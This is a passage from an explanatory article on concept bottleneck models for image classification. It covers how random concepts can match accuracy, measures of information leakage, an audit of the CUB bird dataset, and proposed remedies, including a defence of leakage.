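The final layer can still recover the classifier exactly, as $-0.29 \times \text{curved beak} - 1.36 \times \text{loud music}$. In general, if the network has $d$ deep features, $d$ random concepts are enough to reproduce any linear classifier on those features. With $k < d$ concepts, the bound on the average squared error is proportional to $1 - k/d$. High accuracy is therefore not evidence that the concept names are right.

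As a safeguard, they propose limiting the number of effective concepts, the average number of nonzero weights per class in the final layer. They recommend comparing models at five. The table shows accuracy at that limit for a random layer, Label-free CBM and their own method, which keeps only concepts that an object detector can find in the photographs.

| Photographs and underlying network | Random | Label-free CBM | VLG-CBM |
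|---|---|---|---|
| Ten everyday classes (CIFAR-10), CLIP | 67.6% | 84.1% | 88.6% |
| ImageNet, CLIP | 18.0% | 52.9% | 59.7% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 41.5% | 60.3% | 73.2% |
| Birds, CLIP | 25.4% | 31.4% | 60.4% |
| Birds, ResNet-18 | 68.9% | 53.5% | 75.8% |

The limit works well on ImageNet with CLIP, where it reduces the accuracy of random concepts to 18%. It fails on birds with ResNet-18, where five random concepts per species beat Label-free CBM by 15 points and came within 7 points of the best method. A reader there still could not use accuracy to tell meaningful concepts from meaningless ones.

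Limiting the number of concepts makes explanations more complete. When the researchers kept only the five largest weights per species in Label-free CBM, which had no limit in that test, 49% of its predictions changed. For their own model with five concepts, 0.12% changed. But even a single concept can leak information, as the one-concept X-ray models of Margeloiu and colleagues show.

### Measuring leakage

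Recent measures compare what a score reveals with what the true concept reveals. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) gives this formula for concept-task leakage:

$$\text{leakage} = \frac{I(\text{score};\ \text{class}) - I(\text{true concept};\ \text{class})}{H(\text{class})}$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another, and $H$ is the total uncertainty about the class. A negative result counts as zero. If species A and B are equally common, the true concept gives no information about the species and the score determines it, so the leakage is 1, the maximum. A companion measure, inter-concept leakage, does the same for pairs of concepts.

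A low value for concept-task leakage is hard to interpret by itself. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports leakage of 0.052 for a standard concept bottleneck model and 0.098 for a concept embedding model, which represents each concept by a list of numbers instead of one score. A third design had leakage of 0.002, but only because it predicts the label from the image rather than from its concepts. These figures come from a single training run.

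The measure also depends on what counts as the true concept. In the bird data, Koh and colleagues gave every photograph of a species the same concept labels, chosen by majority vote, to remove annotators' mistakes. If most photographs of a species show a red tail, all of them are labelled "red tail", even those where the tail is out of the picture. A network can then get the concept right by recognising the species from its head, and the formula measures no leakage, because the label reveals as much about the species as the score does. The best model in the table from Havasi and colleagues may have done the same. It got all concepts right in 81.4% of photographs and the species right in 81.7%, as one would expect if it recognised the species and filled in the matching concepts.

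In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) went back to the original notes on each photograph, which agree with the majority-vote labels only about 82% of the time. The best classifier they could train on those notes identified the species in 37.5% of cases, about half the accuracy of concept bottleneck models. This is not a strict ceiling, because a single annotator marked each photograph and sometimes made mistakes.

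To find the source of the extra accuracy, they varied how much of the photograph each concept score could use. When a score could use most or all of it, a linear classifier on the scores identified the species 72% of the time. When each score came from a 33-by-33-pixel patch, this fell to 43%, close to the accuracy from the notes. Joint training raised species accuracy to 55% but lowered concept accuracy from 90% to 71%.

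A score computed from a small patch could still come from the wrong part of the bird. With majority-vote labels, the patch behind a head concept was near the head 80% of the time, but the patch behind a body concept was near the body only 18% of the time. The head had become a proxy for the rest of the bird. Training on the notes for each photograph changed these rates to 59% and 46%, though results for tail and leg concepts remained poor.

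Saralajew and colleagues also blurred the part of the bird that a concept names. In a concept embedding model, this lowered the concept's score by only 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, about 0.017 more than blurring a random area did. Yet the predicted species changed in 19% of cases. The researchers didn't test human corrections, but they explain why such scores would make corrections unreliable. If the final layer has learned to use the "curved beak" score as evidence of a species, a person who corrects the score after looking at the beak gives it a different meaning from the one the layer learned.

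### Remedies, and a defence of leakage

The simplest remedy is to pass on only yes-or-no concepts. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) does this with several slightly different predictions and averages the results. On artificial data whose concepts said nothing about the label, accuracy fell to about 50%, as it should. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) proposes adding a part that predicts each unit's value from its concept alone, which leaves the unit less room for other information. On the bird data, neither remedy would stop a network from inferring a hidden tail from the head, because the majority-vote labels reward that inference.

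Havasi and colleagues add unnamed yes-or-no units beside the named concepts to hold the information those concepts miss, and estimate what share of the relevant information the named concepts contain. When they withheld some concepts in training, the added units recovered the accuracy that a leaking model would have had, and corrections still worked. A person can read the named terms with more confidence, but the formula again contains features that nobody has named.

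Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) argues in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* that some leakage is benign, because lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete. If a model has to recognise reptiles but its list omits "scales", it will be inaccurate without leakage, and its concepts won't fully explain the label. He proposes training that also minimises the error on the label when all the concepts are set to their true values, so that correcting the model's concepts still improves its predictions. Espinosa Zarlenga led the development of concept embedding models, which leak more than standard ones, so he has a stake in the answer.

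His argument is persuasive for a radiologist who wants an accurate model that responds sensibly when she corrects it, but less so for someone reading the weights. Without leakage, the model couldn't separate species A from species B, but its weight on "black wings" would describe black wings. Leakage lets the model get both species right, but the weight then describes something else.
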